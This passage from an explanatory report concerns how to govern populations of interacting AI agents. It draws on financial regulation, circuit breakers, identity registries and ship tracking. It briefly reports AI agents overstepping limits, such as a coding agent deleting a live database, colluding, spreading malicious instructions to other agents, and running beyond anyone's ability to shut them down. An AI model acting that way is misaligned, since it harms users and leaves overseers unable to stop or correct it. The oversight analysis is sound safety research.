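Two groups of researchers have combined these mechanisms into larger designs. Chan and colleagues call their design agent infrastructure. It consists of technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside the agents and shape how they interact with the world. They compare agents to drivers. Driving lessons improve each driver, but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

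The first of the design's three functions is attribution, which covers identity binding, certificates and agent IDs. Each ID belongs to one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can work for different people and deserve different treatment. If an agent splits a harmful task between ten helpers, linked IDs can show that all ten came from the same source.

The next function is to shape interactions. Besides common protocols, Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which are separate entrances to a website or service for agents. If malicious instructions start spreading between agents, the service can close the agent entrance without interrupting human customers. Agents would have a reason to use this entrance if it were faster or allowed more requests. Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might not last, because agents could soon become good at using websites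 built for people. Agents built on OpenClaw now use such websites.

Chan and colleagues also propose oversight layers and commitment devices. Oversight layers flag risky actions and let a person or a trusted program step in. Commitment devices make an agent's promises enforceable. On the lake, the five owners could each put money in escrow and lose it if their agent took more than 10 tonnes a month. A careful owner would then no longer give up fish for nothing. But two petrol stations could use the same device to enforce a high price. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation between agents can harm everyone outside the group. A commitment device therefore needs a rule about which promises it may enforce.

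The last function is response, through rollbacks and incident reports. Agents could file reports, which would help with agents that people run on their own computers. No company monitors those agents, so the other agents they interact with may be the only ones able to report what they do. But attackers could flood the system with convincing false reports, so whoever receives the reports would need to know who sent each one.

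Some of these parts are useful even if only one company adopts them. A buyer with an oversight layer can stop its own agent from overspending, whatever its suppliers do. An agent ID is useful only once other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues take no position on what to build first, but suggest that organisations with few resources might start with the parts that don't depend on adoption by others.

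Their paper catalogues research directions and does not test whether the parts reduce harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than the rest.

### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* goes further and designs a whole market for agents. Tomašev and colleagues assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they use four layers of safeguards.

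The main layer is the design of the market, which includes identity, reputation, circuit breakers and charges for harm to others. Suppose many agents share a database, and one fills it with text that is 95% redundant. The other agents' searches become slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for such text and a low one for new, verifiable information. The fee would have to be set carefully, because duplicate information is sometimes useful. Agents would also register for particular roles, so that one registered as a data analyst could not run code that its role doesn't require.

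Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, so that careless agents don't drive them out. This would work only if customers valued the certificates and could trust them.

Agents would have to meet baseline safety requirements to take part. Each agent would have to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, run inside its own sealed environment and keep records that others can audit. It would also need alignment training suited to dealing with other agents as well as users. Agents' safety certificates would expire as tests improved. With this layer, the design adds to controls on individual agents rather than replacing them.

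Monitoring and oversight sit above these. Automated systems would monitor the market for signs of trouble, and independent human overseers would have the power to investigate and intervene. Testers would keep attacking the market to find weaknesses, and investigators would have tools to reconstruct failures from the logs.

The outermost layer is regulation, including liability law, common standards and international agreements. Insurers would charge riskier agents more and could refuse to cover those without adequate safeguards. Regulators would also limit how much computing power any group of agents could accumulate.

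Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently missed one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all of them. But reputation, insurance, liability and much of the monitoring would all rely on the same identity register. An attacker who corrupted the register could weaken several layers at once, and the share of dangerous events getting past all four could be much closer to one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a related danger, that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture the central systems for their own ends.

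They also argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable model, because overseers can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That advantage depends on agents' messages staying readable and on most agents trading inside the market.

### An agent economy behind a partial barrier

The four-layer design keeps the market apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. *Virtual Agent Economies* explains this idea in more detail, using the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade with each other. People may create one deliberately, or it may emerge as companies adopt agents. The more easily events in the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other, the more permeable the sandbox is. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without a change of course, a highly permeable one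 will emerge by accident.

A separate currency is one way to build a barrier. If agents pay each other in tokens and their owners can exchange only a limited amount for dollars each day, a sudden crash in token prices can't immediately empty anybody's bank account. Overseers would have time to investigate before the losses spread.

Tokens could also make trade fairer. If every user received the same number, their agents could bid with equal budgets for shared resources such as computing time, even if some users had much better agents. Ideally nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover tokens to their own, a standard the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test. A more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need some other way to take part.

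But an agent economy is valuable only if it affects the outside world. The server purchase could not take place in a fully sealed economy, because the buyer needs real servers and the supplier wants real money. Every opening that allows such a purchase can also let out fraud, errors or a dangerous capability. Tomašev and colleagues propose that people approve important actions at these openings, but they accept that too many requests could overwhelm the reviewers.

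They therefore want AI overseers to check ordinary transactions and automated systems to freeze suspicious ones while collecting evidence. Only the most unusual or serious cases would reach human experts. They recommend testing this in small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or dividing irrigation water between farms. Such a trial could compare the same agents with and without a circuit breaker, using real resources but limiting the damage.

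The organisers of a trial can decide how permeable its boundary is, but no single company can do this for the wider economy. A firm that keeps its agents behind a barrier gains little protection if its bank, suppliers and customers let their agents trade freely.

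## What does financial regulation teach about governing a whole system?

A careful bank can still fail if the banks that owe it money fail, or if everyone else sells the assets it owns. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have written many rules for the system as well as for the firms in it. Some worked well, and others made matters worse.

### From checking each bank to guarding the system

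Microprudential regulation aims to keep each financial firm sound. Its main tool is capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before anyone else loses money. Before 2008, regulators mostly assumed that the system would be safe if each bank had enough capital for its own risks.

Suppose ten banks each own $100 million of the same bonds, funded by $90 million of debt and $10 million of capital. A rule requires each bank's capital to be at least 8% of its assets. The bonds then lose 3% of their value, so each bank has $97 million of bonds and $7 million of capital, a ratio of 7.2%. To get back to 8%, a bank can sell $9.5 million of bonds and use the money to repay some of its debt.

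This is prudent for one bank. But if all ten do it, together they sell $95 million of bonds at once. Suppose this pushes the price down by another 3%. Each bank loses $2.6 million more on the bonds it kept, its ratio falls to 5.2%, and it now has to sell another $30 million. Economists call this a fire sale, and in this case the banks all sold because they were following the rule.

Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole system stable. For example, regulators can make banks build up extra capital in good times and let them use it in a downturn, so that the ten banks could keep their bonds. The largest and most connected banks must also hold more capital, because their failure would do more damage. These rules supplement the checks on individual banks.

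Forced selling still happens. In July 2026, shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply, and some investors who had borrowed to buy shares had to sell, which amplified the fall, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that the Bank said the trouble did not spill over into core markets. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the rules made after 2008 helped.

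### How sensible programs caused a crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Investigators from the two US market regulators found that it began when a fund manager's program started selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

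High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then sold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded about 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The program responded to this activity as it would to a busy market, by selling faster.

Many other firms' programs paused trading because prices were moving quickly. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

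The futures exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. The firms' separate pauses had made the crash worse, but this pause for everyone seems to have helped. The evidence is weak, because this was a single event and buyers might have returned anyway. The halt also covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

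### Do circuit breakers work?

US exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of 1987, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it during the Flash Crash of 2010. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, regulators approved a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges replaced this with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. They also lowered the market-wide limits. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

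The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading resumed and the day's fall stayed short of the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later judged that the halts had worked as intended. The halts gave people time to think but could not remove the reason for selling, and share prices kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve announced a large support programme.

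The price bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 separate trading pauses in US shares and funds. A trader who wanted to buy an underpriced fund often could not tell what it was worth, because some of the shares it held had stopped trading. Halting parts of a connected system separately can add to the confusion.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and suspended it four days later. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had reason to sell before the market closed, much as fishing agents might race to catch fish before a lake closes. On 7 January, the market shut within half an hour of opening.

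The proposed circuit breakers across agent platforms could fail in similar ways. For example, if each platform halts separately, a halt on one may cut off information that agents on the others need.

### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which makes a serious mistake on one day in 100. If the mistakes are independent, about ten agents fail each day and the staff can deal with them. If the mistakes all come from one fault in a shared model, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 agents fail on the other day. Each agent is as reliable as before and the average number of failures is the same, but the staff may be unable to cope when the failures are correlated.

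A short calculation shows how much correlation matters. Let the harm from each agent have variance s², a measure of how widely it varies, and let each pair of agents have correlation r. If r is 0, the agents' harms are unrelated, and if it is 1, they rise and fall together. The total harm from n agents has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average harm:

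s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but r stays. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows the effect in the same units as the harm:

| Number of agents | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.38s | 0.53s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.23s | 0.45s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001s | 0.22s | 0.45s |

With a correlation of 0.2, going from 1,000 agents to a million barely changes the spread, while cutting the correlation to 0.05 roughly halves it. Nobody has measured the correlation for agents in use, though Kim and colleagues' finding that models often give the same wrong answer suggests that different models share weaknesses.

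Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this idea into a theory of populations of agents. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In one of their examples, a shared fault has a 3% chance of occurring and would cause one unit of harm per agent. Unrelated mistakes add an average of 0.15 units per agent, so the expected harm is 0.18 units per agent.

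The measure used here is the average over the worst 5% of cases, which many bank regulators also use. With a very large number of agents, unrelated mistakes average out to 0.15 in every case. The shared fault is present in three-fifths of the worst cases and adds 0.6 to the average, bringing it to 0.75. Adding more agents cannot reduce this figure, but removing the shared fault would lower it to 0.15.

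Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should act before a fault appears to limit dependence on any single foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build many products. This has a drawback if the most popular model is also the most reliable. In the table's example with 1,000 agents, cutting r from 0.2 to 0.05 would not help if the replacement models doubled s, and average harm could rise.

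### When one compromised agent becomes many

A shared fault reaches every agent directly, but a fault can also spread from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent in a large random network has contact with eight others, on average, and a compromised agent has a 15% chance of compromising each contact. It then compromises 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 others on average, so the fault can keep spreading. With six contacts, the figure is 0.9, and the fault dies out after reaching about ten agents on average, including the first.

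Nagaraj and Lee calculate that at 1.2 new cases per agent, only slightly above the threshold of one, a large outbreak would reach 31% of all agents. Not every first case leads to a large outbreak, because the chain can break early by chance.

An operator who checks only the technical connections between agents can easily underestimate the number of new cases. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, shared tools and passwords produce 0.8 new cases per compromised agent, which looks safe. But compromised agents also persuade others through ordinary messages, which adds 0.4 and brings the total to 1.2.

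Adding the two figures assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the problem in both ways. If it can only persuade others, and has no stolen password or malicious file to pass on, neither route reaches the threshold and the outbreak dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think the first, more dangerous assumption usually holds in a shared workspace, where the harmful action may be writing a file that other agents read.

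Dividing the population into isolated groups limits how far an outbreak can spread. If each compromised agent compromises two others on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the population. With eight equal groups, an outbreak that starts in one group can reach only about 10% of the population, but an attacker who can start in all eight can still reach 80%. The groups must also be unable to message each other, because separate passwords and tools do not stop an agent in one group from persuading an agent in another.

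### Different models can still move together

Agents that use different models could still share some risks. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model, tool or data source but respond to one another, such as traders who sell more when they see others selling. Suppose each agent causes 0.15 units of harm by itself and adds a fraction of the average harm from the others. If the fraction is 10%, the average settles at 0.15/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.17. If it rises to 60% during a panic, the average reaches 0.15/(1 − 0.6), or about 0.38.

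The harm more than doubles in bad times, even though the agents' own mistakes remain independent. Running more kinds of model would not help, because the agents' responses make them move together. Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that do not rely more heavily on each other under stress, or separating them into groups that face different conditions. Such separation may be impossible in a market-wide panic.

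In a 2025 experiment on whether language models follow the crowd, Hansen and Lee repeated a trading game originally played by finance professionals. The models acted on their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to copy others when doing so was profitable. No experiment has yet tested the assumption that matters most here, that agents copy each other more under stress.

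### Why monitoring cannot undo an irreversible action

If an agent can make irreversible payments, a monitor that spots a fraudulent one a second later can't bring the money back. If such fraud happens at random about once a century, the chance of at least one case within ten years is 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, better monitoring doesn't change this chance. Removing the agent's ability to make the payment reduces it.

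The proof depends heavily on the assumption that monitoring cannot intercept the action in time. But a bank could hold large payments for an hour or require a person to approve them. Nagaraj and Lee would count mandatory approval as prevention, because the agent could no longer complete the payment alone. Their result is therefore more a reason to put oversight before the irreversible step than a case against oversight. Monitoring is still useful after the first bad payment because it can stop later ones.

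### How far to trust the numbers

Nagaraj and Lee describe their paper as preliminary and their numbers as illustrative. For example, they chose the 3% chance of a shared fault to show how the mathematics works and did not estimate it from data. An organisation has almost no data for such an estimate, because it may have seen one failure across all its agents or none.

The network is also simpler than real ones because it assigns contacts at random, whereas a few real agents or services may have thousands. The general idea of a threshold still applies in more realistic networks, but the exact number of contacts at which an outbreak can grow does not.

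Even good records of total harm would leave a regulator unsure what to fix. If many agents fail together, they may share a fault, have infected each other or be copying each other. All three causes can produce the same totals. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that researchers could tell the causes apart by changing which agents can contact each other.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) also argues that the effect of agents on the financial system depends on how firms distribute, connect and supervise them, as well as on how intelligent the models are. This argument is also mainly theoretical. Gong expects that in the near term, financial firms will mostly use agents as supervised assistants with limited powers, which would keep many of these risks small.

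### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

AI agents have no good equivalent of bank capital. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss, whatever caused it, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that there is no agreed way to measure a leaked medical record against a mistaken payment. Safeguards are not interchangeable either, since hiring more reviewers does not make a payment reversible. Insurance or a deposit can cover only the financial losses. The nearest equivalent to a bank's spare capital may be spare staff who can take over when the agents stop.

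A circuit breaker on a stock exchange works because the exchange can refuse to carry out trades. The owner of an online marketplace has similar power over its own site, but nobody has it on the open internet.

The boundary of an agent ecosystem is also unclear. A bank regulator knows which banks exist because a company needs a licence to take deposits, whereas anyone can start an agent. Finance had a milder form of this problem before 2008, when much risky lending took place outside ordinary banks. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, describes a workshop whose participants identified three sources of AI risk to financial stability: AI inside regulated firms, outsiders' AI that affects those firms, and infrastructure that many firms share. Rules for banks apply most easily to the first.

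Bank supervisors also expect a firm to be able to identify who was responsible for a decision. The Mills Review, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in 2026 and quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns that regulators may be unable to identify a responsible person when AI makes the decision. Reed and colleagues add that checking a firm's conduct after the event becomes less effective when its agents act unpredictably.

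### What financial authorities have said about agents

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, reported that regulators were still at an early stage in tracking AI's risks, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). In 2026, several officials warned specifically about agents affecting one another.

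Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison, and that this might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents could also collude and make it harder to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

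Officials differ over how soon to regulate. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and the FSB's chair, wrote in September that authorities should first understand and test AI and establish "credible points of intervention", rather than start with regulation, The Straits Times reports. In a letter published a month earlier by the Financial Stability Board (2026), he concentrated on cyberattacks and asked authorities to support the safe release of powerful models.

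The most detailed guidance so far addresses firms one at a time. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from June, warns that reliance on the same models could make firms behave alike and worsen a crisis, and that several agents may interact in unexpected ways even without colluding. But its 12 recommended practices are voluntary and concern what each firm should do, such as assigning responsibility, testing its AI and managing its suppliers.

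The final version, published on 15 October, calls for closer human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses. Firms should clearly define when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms that agents do not reason like people and that their behaviour can change when they gain new tools or instructions, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports.

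Approval triggers make sense for each firm, but the Flash Crash suggests they may have a side effect when many firms use the same one. If 100 firms tell their trading agents to stop and ask a person whenever prices fall 5%, all the agents may stop buying at the same moment. A regulator could ask firms to choose different triggers, but it would need to know what many of them had chosen.

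## Which institutions could coordinate an agent ecosystem?

A financial regulator can ask many banks how their trading agents are set up. In most other places where agents are likely to interact, it is less clear who could do this.

In a hypothetical seaside town with two very similar guesthouses, travellers use AI agents to book rooms. The agents come from dozens of companies and use three booking platforms, and each agent treats other agents' recent bookings as a sign of quality. One guesthouse happens to get the first few bookings of the season, so more agents choose it. By August the other is nearly empty, though nobody lied, broke a rule or decided that it should fail.

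To correct this, an institution would need the power to make companies change their practices, enough data from different operators to notice the pattern, and a reason to act. The owner of the empty guesthouse would also need some way to hold it to account. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions.

### Platforms and marketplaces

A booking platform could act fastest. It could stop showing agents how many others have booked, or shuffle the order of similar guesthouses, and every agent on its site would have to accept the change. It also has a record of every booking made there.

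So far, the best-known disputes over platforms' power concern access. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon argues that it has the right to decide which software enters its site. Perplexity argues that an agent with a customer's permission should be able to go wherever the customer can. The case may settle who can exclude an agent, but not how agents on the same site should treat each other.

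A platform has no such power elsewhere. If bookings on one platform influence agents on the other two, each platform records only part of the pattern.

A platform's incentives are also mixed. A platform that takes 15% of each booking earns the same whichever guesthouse fills up. If sellers' agents push the price of a room from $100 to $120 and guests keep booking, the platform's commission rises from $15 to $18. The platform may even have built the traveller's agent. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for platforms, developers and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. A guesthouse owner can complain or leave, but leaving is a weak threat when most guests book through the platform.

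### Industry standards bodies

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, has become the main home for standards that connect agents. Google gave it the A2A protocol in June 2025, and IBM later merged a competing protocol into A2A. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also looks after the Model Context Protocol (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

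The Linux Foundation has also taken on other parts of the infrastructure. In May it launched DNS-AID (Linux Foundation, 2026), which lets agents find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. In August it took over TRACE, a standard for proving which software an agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. The computer's hardware authenticates the record, so another company can check it without trusting the agent's owner. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* (2026), the first version focuses on today's agent architectures, but its designers expect to extend it to systems of many agents.

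Companies adopt these standards voluntarily. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, so many developers will get it without looking for it. But the Linux Foundation can't fine a company, make it admit a competitor's agent or order it to stop. It publishes the specifications but doesn't see the messages agents send.

The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 member organisations by February 2026, including JPMorgan and Huawei, and a director at Amazon Web Services chairs its board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its members mostly want agents to connect more easily, so they have less reason to develop rules that slow agents down. Anyone can contribute to its open-source projects, but the board has no particular duty to outsiders such as guesthouse owners.

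At a 2024 retreat summarized in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, participants concluded that regulators cannot create the infrastructure for governing agents by themselves and that private companies will have to build much of it. The companies that run the agents also know which records and checks are practical.

### Sector regulators

Electricity markets show how much power a sector can give one institution. Reid and colleagues note that Tesla's Autobidder software already bids automatically for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Bids in Australia's national electricity market go to a single operator, which must balance supply and demand. In June 2022 many generators held back supply during an energy crisis, so the operator suspended the market for nine days and told generators when to run. Trading software did not cause the crisis, but the operator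 could use the same power if bidding agents disrupted the market.

That power depends on a grid that every generator has to use. Guesthouses have nothing similar, so their owners would have to turn to a general competition or consumer authority. In the UK, the CMA could use its market-wide powers and demand records from the companies, but a full investigation can take 18 months, and the second guesthouse might not survive that long.

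Regulators' responsibilities are also divided by industry, but an agent may book a room, pay for it and share its user's medical needs within a minute. Those actions could involve a consumer authority, a financial regulator and a data protection authority. Financial regulators have thought most about interactions, but their published work on AI agents so far is mainly warnings and voluntary guidance.

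Regulators are more accountable to the public than platforms or standards bodies. Legislatures set their duties, and courts can overturn their decisions.

### AI safety institutes and international bodies

National AI safety institutes have technical knowledge that many regulators lack. The UK's institute has studied cheating by frontier models and the growing share of agent tools that AI writes. Its US counterpart has asked the public about threats specific to multi-agent systems and runs the initiative on agent standards. Australia's institute is named on the cover of the report by Reid and colleagues. The institutes' tests can reveal weaknesses that several developers' models share, but not how deployed agents interact.

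Most institutes depend on developers' cooperation and cannot order a company to change its product. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it can demand documents and impose fines, but its strongest powers apply to developers of general-purpose models.

International bodies have mainly collected evidence and issued advice. *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, found that interactions between agents add to the risks from individual agents. The OECD tracks incidents, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has published voluntary practices for financial firms. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the OECD-led Hiroshima AI Process, but expect both to need new principles for interacting agents.

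International advice can become compulsory when national regulators adopt it. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, authorities struggled to work out which firms were exposed to it, partly because companies had no common identifier. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) helped set up a worldwide system of 20-character codes, called Legal Entity Identifiers. The codes spread because regulators required them. Since 2018, for example, EU investment firms have generally not been allowed to trade for a company without one.

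| Institution | Power to compel | View across operators | Incentive to act | Accountability to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Strong on their own sites | Everything on their own sites | Mixed, because harmful outcomes can be profitable | Complaints, and users who leave |
| Standards bodies | None | Very little | Strong for connecting agents, weaker for restraining them | Mainly to members |
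| Sector regulators | Strong within a sector and country | Can demand firms' records | A legal duty, but only for their own sector | Courts and legislatures |
| AI safety institutes | Little in most countries | Several developers' models, but not live dealings | A mandate to research risks | To governments |
| International bodies | None without national law | What members and the press report | Depends on members agreeing | To member governments |

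### Three jobs without an owner

Some tasks do not fit any of these institutions. Reid and colleagues list several that neither a single company nor a voluntary group can handle alone, including managing agent identity, carrying out emergency halts and sharing incident reports.

A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but has no incentive to do so for agents it doesn't control. Agents that people run on their own computers have no obvious issuer. Cancelling identities is harder than issuing them. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be the best organisation to bring the parties together, but wrote in August 2026 that none had taken on the job.

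Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms raises similar problems, although parts of the solution exist. Software registries can already withdraw a bad release, and emergency response teams coordinate companies' defence against cyberattacks. But suppose malicious instructions start spreading among the agents on the three booking platforms. A platform that pauses bookings for an hour might lose $1 million in sales and face claims from hotels, and the instructions will keep spreading if the other two stay open. Each platform therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and nobody yet has the job of getting them to pause together.

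Public databases of AI incidents, including the OECD's, mostly record harm that has already made the news. Reid and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database. They want companies to share the subtler failures they discover internally, but doing so risks a company's reputation and helps its competitors.

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from US pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. NASA can study the reports but can't punish anyone, which probably makes people more willing to send them. An AI safety institute without enforcement powers might be able to collect and study similar reports about agents.

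### How Let's Encrypt filled one such gap

Websites also once had an identity problem. A secure connection requires a certificate, a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. Before 2015, most site owners had to buy certificates and install them by hand, so many went without.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose backers included Mozilla and Cisco, made certificates free and automatic. A website's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random code for the software to place on the site. If Let's Encrypt then finds the code there, it issues the certificate, because whoever made the request must control the site's domain name.

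Let's Encrypt reported that 81% of page loads used secure connections in early 2020, up from 58% in mid-2017. It was then serving nearly 200 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million a year. The lack of secure connections had persisted, although it was cheap to fix, because no single website owner had reason to pay for a service that everyone could use.

Cheap certificates also needed support from other institutions. An established issuer vouched for Let's Encrypt at the start, so browsers accepted its certificates immediately. Browser makers also began to label sites without secure connections as "not secure". Browser makers can punish careless issuers too. In 2011, attackers used the Dutch company DigiNotar to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

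Agents may now be getting a shared identity system. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans for an Agent Name Service (ANS) in June and launched it in November. ANS ties each agent to a domain name that its operator owns. The operator proves control of the domain through the same automated method that Let's Encrypt uses, according to Feedbagel's *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service (ANS)*. ANS then issues certificates and adds the registration to a public log. Anyone who receives a request from the agent can check that the registration exists and has not been revoked, and that the agent holds the right key.

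This partly fills the gap that Reid and colleagues described in August. But It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* notes that ANS covers only an agent's identity. Each platform has to add the identity check itself and decide what the agent may do. Eleven organisations are involved so far. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, holds three of the five seats on the first steering committee. But an election is due within a year, and after it no company may hold half or more of the seats.

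The comparison with websites is weaker when a dishonest owner wants many identities. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain but not that they are honest, so fraudulent sites get certificates too. If domains cost $10 a year, the supplier with 180 false reviewers could give each its own domain for $1,800 a year. ANS can also record a Legal Entity Identifier, which would help expose the common owner if platforms required one, but most private individuals don't have one.

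In 2020, Let's Encrypt found a mistake in its checks that affected about three million website certificates. It left more than a million of them in place past the revocation deadline because cancelling them would have disrupted too many websites. An issuer of agent identities would face the same choice between revoking faulty credentials and avoiding disruption if hospitals or payment systems depended on the agents.

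Agents also lack an equivalent of browsers. A few companies made the browsers that most people used, so their decisions affected almost every website. Cloud providers or payment networks might be able to play that role by refusing to serve agents without a valid identity.

### What ship tracking can and cannot teach

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz take shipping as their model. They want AI agents to have a visibility similar to that of large ships, through registries, unique IDs and central incident reporting. The International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, requires passenger ships and most other ships above a certain size to carry Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitters, which broadcast each ship's identity, position, course and speed.

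International shipping rules can be enforced without a world government. The International Maritime Organization writes the rules, the country where a ship is registered certifies that the ship complies, and other countries can inspect it in their ports and detain it if it doesn't. A ship can ignore the rules at sea, but it eventually has to dock. An agent similarly needs a computer to run on and usually a way to pay, so cloud providers and banks could check whether agents comply and refuse service to those that don't.

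The ship-tracking system still misses many vessels. Crews can switch off the transmitter or broadcast a false position, and owners can register in a lenient country. In 2024, researchers led by Global Fishing Watch used satellite images to estimate that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, though many of these were not required to broadcast. A register of agents would probably have similar gaps, and careful operators would be the easiest to find.

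Ships are also much easier to count than AI agents, because each ship has one hull. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several running copies of different models. If a registered agent starts 500 copies and closes them five minutes later, the register might show one agent or 501. A rule could count owners instead, but investigators would still need to know which copy did what.

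Captains benefit from broadcasting because being visible helps them avoid collisions. An agent that identifies itself may gain trust, but a shop may also block it or charge it more. Voluntary disclosure will therefore probably work less well for agents than for ships.

### One authority, a few platforms or divided powers

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli compares three ways to organise an agent ecosystem. The first is a single sovereign, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder. Baronchelli thinks a few platforms are more likely to end up in charge, each governing its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. He prefers a third arrangement, more like the way markets are governed, in which different institutions hold different powers.

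A central authority makes most sense for jobs that fail if anyone is left out. One order could pause all three booking platforms at once, so none would lose customers to the others. The authority's job could also be very narrow. For example, a single non-profit, ICANN, coordinates the internet's address system at the top level, while hundreds of companies register individual names.

Governments would have to agree on who runs a central authority, and its mistakes would affect everyone. Some agents might also be out of its reach. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the attacking agents' models were on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have switched those computers off as a last resort, as Hyperdimensional points out. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that run on decentralised networks, hold their own digital money and can keep operating without any one person's permission.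 The authority might struggle to find a computer it could switch off to stop them.

The case for platforms is that they already have the data, the engineers and the power to act. They can also try different rules. If one platform hides the number of recent bookings and its smaller guesthouses do better, the others can copy it. A regulator that imposed one rule on everyone would learn more slowly.

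This arrangement is weak when harm crosses platforms. If one platform's agents harm a guesthouse that sells through another, each platform can blame the other. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) also warns that agents controlled by dominant platforms would make it harder for users to leave. It proposes user-controlled agents, open standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. A traveller with such an agent could at least compare all three platforms.

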